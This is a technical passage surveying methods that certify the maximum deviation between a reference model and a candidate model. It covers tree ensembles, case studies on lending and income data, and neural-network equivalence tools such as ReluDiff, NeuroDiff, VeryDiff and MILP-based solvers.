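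The result still limits how far the probabilities can differ. If the log-odds never differ by more than 1, the probabilities never differ by more than 0.245, with the largest difference occurring when one is 0.378 and the other is 0.622. However, the input with the largest difference in log-odds may not be the one with the largest difference in probability.

### Searching tree ensembles

The output of an ensemble depends on one leaf from every tree. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Most are unreachable by any input because their leaves do not all overlap. But finding the highest total among the reachable ones is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

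*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a graph problem. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair. If a clique contains one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all of those leaves, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common region. This isn't true of all shapes, since three discs can overlap in pairs without having a point common to all three.

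For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the exact search takes on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. In the example with 100 trees, the second figure is about 2.6 million for two features, and each additional feature multiplies it by 1,600.

Chen and colleagues therefore also computed bounds. The crudest bound adds up the highest leaf of every tree and ignores whether these leaves overlap. The program tightens it by merging the trees in small groups, keeping only the combinations of leaves that overlap, and adding up the highest values again. It can stop after any round. On one physics dataset, an exact solver took 68 minutes per input to find how far the input could move before its class changed. The merging method took 1.29 seconds and certified a distance 79% as large.

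*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) replaced the rounds with a search that adds one tree at a time. For each tree it has not reached, the search uses the most extreme leaf that overlaps all the leaves chosen so far. These leaves may not overlap one another, so the total is an upper bound. Each completed clique gives a witness.

You can follow the method by hand if the lender's model averages two trees. The first tree gives 0.3 for incomes up to $40,000 and 0.7 for higher incomes. The second gives 0.5 for debt ratios up to 60% and 0.1 for higher ratios. The reference is the same as before.

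1. The search starts in the reference leaf with the output 0.9, for debt ratios up to 50%. The second tree's 0.1 leaf does not overlap it, so the model's lowest possible output is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4. The deviation is 0.5, and an applicant with low income and low debt is a witness.
2. In the other reference leaf, with the output 0.2, the model's highest possible output is the average of 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.6. Its lowest is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2. No deviation here can exceed 0.4, so the search skips the whole branch.

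The maximum is 0.5, and the search completed only one of the possible combinations. If it had stopped after the first step, the witness would still have given a lower bound of 0.5.

Devos and colleagues had already stated a general problem that includes the comparison of two ensembles. The problem is to choose an input for each model, subject to any constraint, to maximize the difference between the outputs. If the two inputs must be identical, the solution gives the largest amount by which one model exceeds the other. Most of their experiments, however, maximized the output of a single ensemble. They generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, with 25 to 500 trees and a limit of 30 seconds. The gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in over 95% of problems on three datasets and in 69% on the fourth.

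Wei and colleagues adapted this search by adding the reference tree to the graph as one more tree. When the region is a union of balls, the program also has to check that all the leaves in a clique meet the same ball. Otherwise it might combine leaves that touch the region in different places.

#### Later work on ensembles

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) compares two models to shrink boosted ensembles, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The pruning method removes some trees, and the program then maximizes the score difference between the pruned ensemble and the original over the whole feature space. It either certifies that the two always choose the same class or returns inputs on which they differ, which the pruning method then takes into account.

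Large models are still hard to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size, and that checking robustness to small input changes took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset.

Narrower questions can be answered much faster. *CERBO* (2026) certifies recourse, meaning changes that would get a rejected person accepted. For boosted ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, it took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. This does not show that the maximum deviation of such an ensemble could be found as quickly. As Devos and colleagues point out, restricting the search to the neighbourhood of one known input rules out most leaves before the search begins, while a lender's region may rule out hardly any.

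### What the case studies found

Wei and colleagues applied these methods to US mortgage applications from 2018, the Adult Income census data and loans from Lending Club. Each reference was a decision tree with eight leaves, and D was the absolute difference between predicted probabilities. The regions were balls around the test inputs, with radii from zero up to a size that covered the whole input space. The researchers scaled numerical features so that a radius of 1 is one standard deviation.

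In the mortgage data, the reference tree had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials) of 70.9%. The additive models reached about 72.3%, so a lender would have had some reason to switch. The largest deviations towards approval came from the conflict over preapproval requests and debt ratios above 52%, described in the first section. As the radius grew, the search also changed other features in the applicant's favour. The share of the property's value that the applicant wanted to borrow fell from 74% with only the test inputs to about 32% or less at radii of 0.2 and above.

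In the opposite direction, the search combined everything that counted against an applicant in the leaf where the tree always gave 0.652. Even at a radius of 0.1, the loan was at least as large as the property's value and income was at most $28,500.

Because the search tends towards extremes, it can return very odd applicants. For a logistic regression model (an additive model in which every numerical term is a straight line) on the Lending Club data, one search returned an applicant with an annual income of $100 and debt payments of 999% of income. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether these values satisfied the formulas that link income, debt and interest. Deviations were much smaller for the other additive models on these data, probably because their terms level off at extreme values, while a straight line keeps rising or falling.

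#### A suspicious dip in the income data

The Adult Income task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The largest deviation for an additive model mostly occurred among married, well-educated people with large capital gains. The reference tree gave these people a 0.996 probability of high income. Capital loss contributed most to the deviation, and the search returned losses between $1,598 and $1,759.

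The model's term for capital loss had a strange dip at these values. People who report such losses to offset gains usually have high incomes, so Wei and colleagues suspected that the dip was an artefact, though they did not establish its cause. Someone who read every plot of the model might also have spotted the dip, but the search found it directly.

The search found the suspicious interval only when the region was large enough. At radii from 0.1 to 0.6, it returned losses below $80, and the interval first appeared at 0.8. An assessor who checked only a radius of 0.5 would have missed it.

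#### Radius and model size

For the logistic regression and other additive models, the maximum over the test inputs alone was lower than the maximum over balls around them, so testing on data would have understated the worst case. But on the mortgage data, the results for decision trees and random forests stayed the same at every radius.

More complex models did not always deviate more. On the income data, decision trees with nine or ten leaves had a maximum deviation of only 0.114, and the deviation stayed moderate up to 26 leaves. Beyond a certain complexity, accuracy stopped improving while the deviation kept rising, so the lender has good reason to choose a simpler model.

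For random forests on the income data, the certified upper bound fell as the number of trees increased. Wei and colleagues suggest that averaging more trees makes the model smoother. That is plausible, but the true maximum may not have fallen, because the bound may be looser for the smaller forests. Showing a real decrease would require a witness from a small forest with a deviation above the upper bound for a large one. Witnesses became harder to find within the two-hour limit as the forests grew. On the Lending Club data, the upper bound stayed near 0.7 regardless of the number of trees.

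### Does interpretability help with safety?

Wei and colleagues see these results as a quantitative reason to prefer interpretable models. People generally regard single trees and additive models as interpretable, and these are the models whose maximum deviation is easy to compute.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies, among other problems, whether fixing certain features guarantees a model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is a maximum deviation problem with a constant reference and a box-shaped region. For a single tree, it can be solved in time polynomial in the tree's size. For ensembles, it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, even if every tree is tiny, but it becomes manageable if the number of trees is small and fixed.

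But a model can be easy to check without being easy to read. Nobody could understand a tree with 6,003 nodes by reading it, yet Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compared trees of that size in under eight minutes. Researchers can also design ensembles to be easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) spaces the thresholds in different trees so far apart that a small change to any one feature can affect at most one tree. A program can then analyse each tree separately and combine the results quickly. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea from majority voting to boosted trees. These ensembles are no easier to read than others, and the guarantees cover only small changes to an input.

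Models that are easy to read can also be hard to check. A linear model is among the easiest to read, but Bassan and colleagues show that an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to analyse. The check is easy because the leaves are boxes or the features contribute separately, and readable models often happen to have these properties. For piecewise smooth functions, Wei and colleagues define an interpretable function as one that splits easily into a few smooth pieces, so the advantage of interpretable functions is partly a matter of definition.

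A model's maximum deviation from the reference can be large even when it is easy to check. Some of the logistic regression models on the income data, though readable, had maximum deviations above 0.94. It is useful to discover this quickly.

The stronger argument for interpretability is that it helps the assessor explain a deviation once the search has found it. An additive model is a sum, so the assessor can see how much each feature contributed to the largest deviation. Wei and colleagues traced one to capital loss this way. A forest's upper bound has no such breakdown, which leaves an expert with less information for deciding which model is right. Fitting a readable surrogate to the forest would solve this only if someone could also bound the surrogate's error across the whole region.

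## Certified bounds on the difference between two neural networks

The simplest way to bound the difference between two neural networks is the crude proof from the first section, which bounds each network's output and subtracts. An even smaller example shows why the result is so loose. Take two networks with one unit each:

f0(x) = ReLU(x)
f(x) = ReLU(1.1x)

For x between −1 and 1, f0 outputs values from 0 to 1 and f outputs values from 0 to 1.1. Interval subtraction uses the rule [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], so f − f0 lies between −1 and 1.1, which certifies a bound of 1.1. The true maximum is 0.1, at x = 1. The bound is 11 times too large because interval subtraction pairs the highest output of f, which occurs at x = 1, with the lowest output of f0, which occurs only when x is zero or less.

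A program can avoid some of this error by keeping formulas instead of ranges. Without the ReLUs, it could subtract x from 1.1x to get 0.1x, which gives the exact answer. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) explains why this stops working in real networks. If a unit's sum can be positive or negative within the region, no single linear formula describes the output of its ReLU. The tools of the time then replaced the formula with a plain range, losing the information about how the output depends on x.

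### Product networks

An assessor can also build a product network, a single network that feeds the same input to both models and subtracts their outputs. The assessor can then try to bound its output with any tool for single networks. A sound and complete tool will, in theory, eventually get as close to the true maximum as the assessor wants, but in practice it approximates the ReLUs in each half separately and subtracts near the end, so most of the error from interval subtraction remains.

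Paulsen and colleagues showed this with two identical copies of one network, whose difference is zero everywhere. They gave the product network to two leading verifiers of the time. ReluVal, which splits the region when its bounds are too loose, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly does not split the region, so running it longer would not have helped. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved in less than a second that the difference was below an arbitrarily small number.

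Single-network tools have improved a great deal since 2020. *Revisiting Differential Verification* notes that in 2024 Habeeb and Prabhakar used a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, to challenge the poor reputation of product networks. The comparison below also uses α,β-CROWN on product networks.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

Differential verification bounds the difference between the networks at every layer, instead of only at the end. In the example, the sums that enter the two ReLUs are 1.1x and x. They differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. A ReLU only raises negative numbers to zero, so it cannot increase the difference between two numbers. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.1, which is the exact maximum.

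In a larger network, each unit in f needs a counterpart in f0. Suppose a unit in f receives the value v with weight w, and its counterpart receives v0 with weight w0. Adding and subtracting w·v0 gives

w·v − w0·v0 = w·(v − v0) + (w − w0)·v0

For each incoming connection, the program multiplies the old difference by f's weight, then adds the weight difference times f0's value. It sums the results over all incoming connections and adds any difference between the units' constants to get the new difference.

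For example, suppose a second layer multiplies the output by 2 in f0 and by 2.1 in f. The difference of at most 0.1 from the first layer contributes at most 0.21. The weight difference of 0.1 multiplies a value of at most 1, so it contributes at most 0.1. The total bound is 0.31, which is again the true maximum, while interval subtraction gives 2.31.

As an example, Paulsen and colleagues compare a network with two inputs and two hidden layers to a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. The first unit computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2 in the original and 2·x1 − 2·x2 in the copy, with x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 between 1 and 5. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Bounding the unit separately in each network and subtracting the intervals gives a range of −11.3 to 12.9. At the output layer, the bounds on the difference are −0.53 to 6.81 with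 tracking and −25.76 to 22.93 with interval subtraction.

### Where the looseness enters

Most of the error comes from the ReLUs rather than the weighted sums, and its size depends on whether the units are stable. A unit is stable if its weighted sum keeps the same sign throughout the region, so that its ReLU either always passes the sum through or always outputs zero. If the sum can take either sign, the unit is unstable.

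Let v and v0 now be the sums that enter the ReLU in f and f0, and let d = v − v0. There are nine combinations:

| Unit in f0 | Unit in f | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | On | d |
| Off | On | v |
| On | Off | −v0 |
| Off | Unstable | ReLU(v) |
| Unstable | Off | −ReLU(v0) |
| On | Unstable | the larger of d and −v0 |
| Unstable | On | the smaller of d and v |
| Unstable | Unstable | somewhere between 0 and d |

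When both units are stable, the difference is linear and the program adds no error. When one is off and the other is unstable, the difference is the unstable unit's output (negated if that unit is in f0), which the program has to approximate anyway. In the last three rows, the difference is nonlinear in a new way, so the program has to enclose it in a wider set.

The one-unit example belongs in the last row. Before the ReLU, d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the program computes the same range for the difference after the ReLU, although that difference is never negative. This error doesn't change the largest absolute difference, which is still 0.1, but a later layer can multiply the error.

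ReluDiff's published algorithm gave a looser bound than the table in this last case. When d could take either sign, it used f's highest value as the upper limit, which is 1.1 in the example. Paulsen and colleagues note in a footnote that a tighter limit is valid, but that they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

### Splitting the region

If the bound is too loose, the program can split the region and bound each part separately. The largest of these bounds is valid for the whole region. In the example, splitting at zero makes every unit stable. Both units are off for negative x, where the difference is 0, and on for positive x, where it is 0.1x. This gives the exact range of the difference, from 0 to 0.1.

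When there are many inputs, it matters which one is split. ReluVal splits the input with the most influence on the output, which it estimates by multiplying the input's range by the slope of the output. ReluDiff uses the slope of the difference instead. In an example by Paulsen and colleagues, x1 has more influence than x2 on the output (1.65 against 0.5), but much less on the difference (0.15 against 1). Splitting x1 would therefore tighten the bound on the difference only slightly.

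Tighter bounds also mean fewer splits. For one property of 42 aircraft-collision networks, ReluVal checked more than 66 million parts, while ReluDiff checked about 66,000.

Splitting does not make every tool complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* gives no completeness guarantee for its tool, which only splits along the input axes. Even if the bounds keep getting closer to the true maximum difference, they may never show whether the difference stays within a tolerance exactly equal to that maximum.

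### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digit recognition, or human activity recognition from phone sensors. They compared each network with a copy that stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties within 30 minutes each, and neither ReluVal nor DeepPoly proved more than 413.

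These pairs were about as favourable to ReluDiff as possible, since rounding to 16 bits barely changes the weights. Even so, ReluDiff succeeded for only 22 of 100 images on the largest digit network (4,096 hidden units) when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels.

Later in 2020, Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, made two improvements. The first replaces flat bounds with sloped ones. Suppose both units are unstable and d lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff carries forward only the range from −0.4 to 0.4, which is 0.8 wide. NeuroDiff uses the limits

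d/2 − 0.2 ≤ difference after the ReLU ≤ d/2 + 0.2

These limits are only 0.4 apart at any given input. They also still contain d, a formula in the inputs, so parts of d can cancel in later layers.

The second improvement represents an uncertain difference with a variable. Suppose a difference between −0.4 and 0.4 reaches a later unit by two routes, with weights of 1 and −1. Interval subtraction gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. If the program instead represents the difference as x3, it computes x3 − x3 = 0.

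Symbolic variables slow the computation down, and in NeuroDiff each new variable replaces the earlier ones it depends on. NeuroDiff therefore adds them only for unstable units in the earliest layers, whose errors have the most layers in which to grow.

Paulsen and Wang give the bounds for a small network and its rounded copy, with both inputs between −2 and 2:

| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
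|---|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds and names | −1.65 | 1.18 |

The two improvements work much better together. On the largest digit network, with changes of up to 8 grey levels, an upgraded ReluDiff gave an average bound of 3.80 before any splitting. Adding names alone reduced it to 3.77, sloped bounds alone to 2.39, and both together to 1.30. This is expected because a name can cancel only if it remains in a formula, and flat bounds turn formulas back into ranges at the next unstable unit.

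NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels out of 255 on this network, while ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4. Paulsen and Wang correctly point out that the larger region has about 10^138 times the volume, but this ratio mostly reflects the number of pixels (784) rather than the two-level improvement.

### Recurrent networks

*DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended difference tracking to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own output back in at the next step. Instead of ReLU, these networks usually use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid σ, which turns log-odds into a probability.

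If a unit's sum is z in one network and z + d in the other, the difference after the sigmoid is σ(z + d) − σ(z). For a fixed d, this difference is largest at z = −d/2, where the two sums are equally far on either side of zero, around the steepest part of the curve. If the range of z doesn't include −d/2, the extreme is at one end of the range. The program can therefore find the exact limits by checking a short list of cases.

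The method is harder to apply to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that multiplies several S-shaped functions together. For LSTMs, DiffRNN estimates the limits with a numerical optimizer, which could miss the true extreme. A solver then checks the limits, and DiffRNN widens them until the solver can prove that they hold.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues repeated the test with identical networks. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, could not prove a bound below 2 on the difference, while DiffRNN could prove any positive bound. Across their benchmarks, DiffRNN's bounds were on average 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN's. As with ReluDiff, the networks in each benchmark pair differed only in that one had its weights rounded from 32 bits to 16.

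### Zonotopes and VeryDiff

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (final version 2025) introduced VeryDiff, a tool that uses zonotopes instead of ranges and pairs of formulas. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In the plane, two vectors give a parallelogram, and more vectors add more sides. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional cube.

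Zonotopes suit neural networks because a weighted sum turns one zonotope into another without error. Units also share the varying numbers, so the program keeps much of the information about how the units depend on each other.

The one-unit example shows how this works. Write the input as x = e1, where e1 varies between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) is not linear, but it always lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The program takes the line halfway between these limits and adds a new varying number for the error. It does the same for ReLU(1.1x):

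ReLU(x): 0.5·e1 + 0.25 + 0.25·e2
ReLU(1.1x): 0.55·e1 + 0.275 + 0.275·e3

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

0.05·e1 + 0.025 + 0.275·e3 − 0.25·e2

which ranges from −0.55 to 0.6. This is better than the 1.1 from interval subtraction, because most of the e1 terms cancel. But the error terms e2 and e3 are separate, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the bound is still six times too large.

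VeryDiff therefore carries a third zonotope for the difference itself, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. In the example, the difference is 0.1·e1 before the ReLU. Both units are unstable, so VeryDiff halves the slope and adds one error term:

0.05·e1 + 0.05·e4

The difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so the exact bound is 0.1. In larger networks, VeryDiff applies the rule for weighted sums and the nine ReLU cases layer by layer. If the final range exceeds the tolerance, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

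### How well VeryDiff performs

*Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, which it treats as the fastest verifier in the 2024 competition. Each query is a check of whether one pair of networks satisfies one property over one region. The table shows how many queries each tool certified, and how many VeryDiff certified with difference tracking switched off.

| Networks | Property | Queries | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without tracking | α,β-CROWN |
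|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Digits | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Particle jets | δ-top-1 equivalence | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

In each pair, the second network was a pruned version of the first. The jet classifiers also received some further training after pruning. They sort particle collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a network has to be very small to keep up with the data.

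Tracking raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352 for the digits but made almost no difference for the aircraft networks. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so VeryDiff can make up for loose bounds by splitting the region many times, which is infeasible with the digits' 784 pixels. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on the aircraft networks must therefore come mainly from other parts of its design, perhaps its fast propagation and choice of splits.

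VeryDiff also found counterexamples to 153 of the aircraft queries, so it settled all but three. On the digits, it found 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, which begins with a dedicated search for inputs that violate the property, found 110. An assessor with both tools would do well to use α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples and VeryDiff to find upper bounds.

The totals for the jet classifiers are low partly because most of the queries were false. Counterexamples refuted 1,427 of the 1,600, so at most 173 could have been proved, and VeryDiff proved 77. The input regions were also large boxes, extending up to three standard deviations in every input, rather than small balls around data points. α,β-CROWN proved at least one query for ten of the jet networks. VeryDiff proved agreement down to a lower confidence threshold than α,β-CROWN for seven of these networks and down to the same threshold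 for the other three.

VeryDiff had a median speedup of 324.5 over α,β-CROWN on the jet queries that both tools solved. There were at most 18 of these, because α,β-CROWN solved no more than that. The corresponding medians were 15.4 on the aircraft networks and 516.9 on the digits, but *Revisiting Differential Verification* warns that the digit figure may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings reserved 80% of its time for refining bounds on individual units. Every tool ran on a single processor thread, which probably disadvantaged α,β-CROWN, since it can use graphics processors.

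The digit queries in the table all concern one small network, with only 5% of its 200 hidden units pruned. A harder set of 3,200 queries also included larger networks, and pruning removed 21% or 51% of the weights before retraining. VeryDiff certified 484 of these queries with tracking and 106 without it. Tracking therefore still helps after retraining, but about three quarters of the queries remained unsettled after the two-minute limit on each.

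### Why tracking does not help with top-1 equivalence

It would be natural to expect a tight bound on the difference to help prove top-1 equivalence, but it usually does not.

Suppose f0 chooses class A over class B. Its lead, the score for A minus the score for B, is then zero or more. Suppose also that tracking has proved that the lead in f differs from the lead in f0 by at most r. It follows that

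lead in f ≥ 0 − r

The right side is negative unless r is zero. For any nonzero r, f could still choose B wherever f0's lead is small enough. The argument does not depend on zonotopes, so a better representation of the difference would not help.

δ-top-1 equivalence avoids this problem, because high confidence guarantees f0 a minimum lead. At δ = 0.9, that minimum is 2.197, so

lead in f ≥ 2.197 − r

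Now any r below 2.197 completes the proof. VeryDiff applies this idea by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, to search the three zonotopes for values at which f0's lead is large enough but f scores another class higher. If none exist, f must choose the same class as f0.

The experiments are consistent with this account. With tracking, VeryDiff completed fewer proofs of top-1 equivalence: 885 instead of 895 on one set of digit queries, and 1,401 instead of 1,433 on another. The extra computation for tracking took time that VeryDiff could otherwise have spent splitting the region.

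For δ-top-1 equivalence, tracking helped most at moderate thresholds. In one case, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking, it made four times as many splits and had covered only 19% of the region when it timed out after ten minutes. The benefit shrank as δ approached 1, apparently because the guarantee then covers so few inputs that the proof is easy with or without tracking. *Revisiting Differential Verification* conjectures that tracking helps most at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, which would be convenient because lower thresholds also give more useful guarantees.

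### When the weights move apart

In the rule for weighted sums, the term (w − w0)·v0 adds new difference at every layer, so tracking works best when the weights are almost the same. In the extreme case, a single network receives two slightly different inputs, so the weight difference is zero and the only difference to track comes from the inputs.

Athavale and colleagues built their 2026 tool TwoSafe on top of VeryDiff's code to check whether small changes to an input can alter a confident classification anywhere in the input region. They report that the best earlier method handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units, while TwoSafe handled networks with one layer of 500 units or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They also checked the core of their soundness proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but this does not rule out errors in the tool's code.

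At the other extreme, tracking can be worse than the naive method. Let f0(x) = ReLU(x) and f(x) = ReLU(−x), again with x between −1 and 1. The sums inside the ReLUs differ by 2x, which can reach 2 in magnitude, so tracking alone gives a bound of 2. Interval subtraction gives 1, which is the true maximum. ReluDiff would also return 1, but only because it limits the difference by each unit's own range.

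*Revisiting Differential Verification* measured this effect on small networks that classify grains of rice. For each pair of networks, it added up the absolute differences between their weights. When the total was below 20, tracking sped up VeryDiff by a median factor of more than 100. The speedup shrank as the total grew, which happens with heavier pruning, further training and more layers.

Tracking also helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two, partly because deeper pairs have more weights that can differ, and probably also because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore suggests that engineers who plan to verify equivalence should make their networks wider rather than deeper.

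Two networks can also compute similar functions with very different weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged. But the program then pairs units with the wrong counterparts, and the weight differences may be large. Nothing makes separately trained networks order their units the same way, so tracking may give a poor bound even if the networks behave almost identically.

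Differential verification is therefore best suited to comparing a reference network with a lightly modified copy, such as a pruned version of a network a lender already trusts. It is poorly suited to a lender replacing a scorecard with a neural network, because the scorecard has no hidden units to pair with those of the network.

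## Exact search with solvers, and why it is hard

Differential verification works best when the hidden units of the two networks correspond. A general-purpose solver doesn't need this correspondence, because it treats each network as a list of constraints on a shared input. It also finds the exact maximum deviation if given enough time, but the main problem is how much time it needs.

### Writing the comparison as an optimization problem

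A network's weighted sums are linear equations, which optimization solvers handle well. Its ReLUs are not linear, so the usual method, the big-M encoding, adds a binary variable a for each one. The variable is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the unit's sum s stays between L and U in the region, where L is negative and U is positive. Four inequalities then make h equal to ReLU(s):

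h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ U·a
h ≤ s − L·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the encoding also covers convolutions, max-pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks. The encoding can't represent softmax exactly, so Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz compared classifiers by their scores before softmax in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (2020).

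To compare two networks, the assessor encodes both with the same input variables and maximizes the difference between their outputs. For the one-unit pair from the previous section, f0(x) = ReLU(x) and f(x) = ReLU(1.1x) with x between −1 and 1, the whole program is:

maximize h − h0, subject to
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
h0 ≥ 0, h0 ≥ x, h0 ≤ a0, h0 ≤ x + (1 − a0)
h ≥ 0, h ≥ 1.1x, h ≤ 1.1·a, h ≤ 1.1x + 1.1·(1 − a)
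a0 and a are each 0 or 1

Because both units use the same x, the solver avoids the error of interval subtraction.

This program finds the largest amount by which f exceeds f0. A second program maximizes h0 − h, and the larger of the two results is the maximum absolute difference. For several outputs, the assessor can repeat this for each.

### Branch and bound

Solvers usually search such programs by branch and bound. The example needs only one split:

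1. **Relax.** The solver lets a0 and a take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which it can solve quickly. The optimum is 0.55, at x = 0 and a = 0.5.
2. **Bound.** Relaxing only adds possibilities, so the true maximum is at most 0.55. But both real networks output 0 at x = 0, so this input is only a witness for a deviation of 0.
3. **Split.** The solver tries a = 1 and a = 0 separately. With a = 1, h equals 1.1x and x cannot be negative, so the new bound is 0.1, at x = 1. The real networks do differ by 0.1 there, which settles this branch.
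4. **Discard.** With a = 0, h is 0 and h0 is never negative, so the difference cannot exceed 0. That is below the witness of 0.1, and the solver drops the branch.

The solver never had to fix a0. The second program has a maximum of 0, so the maximum deviation is 0.1.

Each split fixes one unit as on or off. Once every unit is fixed, both networks are linear and the relaxation is exact, so the search must end.

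The search can still take far too long. Two networks with 84 hidden units between them have up to 2^84 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^25. Branch and bound is practical only if it can discard large groups of patterns early, which requires tight relaxations.

The bound therefore depends heavily on the limits L and U. If the assessor had established only that 1.1x lies between −11 and 11, the first bound in the example would have been 5.5 instead of 0.55. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) lists three ways to compute the limits: interval arithmetic, linear programs and smaller mixed-integer programs. Tight limits can also show that a unit is stable, and a stable unit needs no binary variable.

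### Stopping early

An assessor can stop the search at any time and still have valid lower and upper bounds on the worst-case disagreement. The lower bound is the largest disagreement found so far, and the upper bound is the highest upper bound among the branches the solver has not discarded.

If the assessor had stopped after step 2 and tried x = 1 by hand, they would have known only that the maximum was between 0.1 and 0.55. The gap of 0.45 measures the remaining uncertainty about the maximum, but it doesn't show which end is far from it. Here the witness was already the best possible and the upper bound was 5.5 times too high. In another problem, the bound could be exact and the witness poor.

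The upper bound also depends on the solver's arithmetic. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) describe a linear-programming solver that returned drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on the queries it had run before, and sometimes reported the problem as infeasible. If a branch is wrongly reported as infeasible, the search may discard the largest deviation, so they confirmed each such result with exact fractions before dropping the branch.

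### Integer programming in practice

Kleine Büning and colleagues built a tool called MILPEquiv on this encoding. They tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 input pixels and hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They compared this network with pruned copies and with smaller networks trained to imitate it.

Their main experiments measured how far an input can move from the centre of a cluster of similar images before the two networks choose different classes. The researchers minimized the distance from the centre to an input where the networks disagree. Maximizing the radius fails because the solver can pick the centre itself, where the networks agree, and return an unlimited radius.

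These searches took one to 30 minutes on a two-core laptop. A looser property, which only requires the reference's class to be among the other network's top two, was harder to check. Those searches hit a three-hour limit and gave only upper and lower bounds on the radius. Pruning up to half of the weights had little effect on the radius at which the classes first differed, but pruning 80% or 90% reduced it.

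One witness was an image that the researchers read as a zero. So did the original network, but a copy with 20% of its weights pruned classified it as a six. For another witness, the researchers thought the original network was the one that made the mistake. Kleine Büning (2022), in *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks*, put the method's limit at networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

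### Logical solvers

Eleftheriadis and colleagues used an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

(s ≥ 0 and h = s) or (s < 0 and h = 0)

The full formula combines both networks with the constraint that their outputs differ by at least ε. A solution gives a witness, an input on which the networks disagree by at least that much, and a proof that no solution exists establishes ε-equivalence. This method is also complete, but it only determines whether a witness exists, so the disagreement it finds may exceed ε only slightly. For this reason, Kleine Büning and colleagues preferred to maximize the disagreement.

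Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on a laptop. In about 26 minutes, it proved that a digit network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units was equivalent to an identical copy. The result depended on the copy being identical. When they changed two parameters at random in a much smaller network of 7,960 parameters, every check ran past the ten-minute limit.

For networks with different structures, the largest pair that Z3 proved equivalent had 65 hidden units in total. These networks classified ten-bit strings, so they had only 1,024 genuine inputs. Running both networks on every input would have been far quicker.

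Counterexamples were much easier to find, because a solver can stop at the first one but has to rule out every input to complete a proof. For digit networks with a combined 600 hidden units, Z3 found a counterexample in about two minutes.

### Path enumeration

NNEquiv, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, takes a more geometric approach. It pushes the whole region through the first network, cutting it in two wherever a ReLU could be on or off, then does the same with each piece in the second network. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so a linear program can find the largest difference there.

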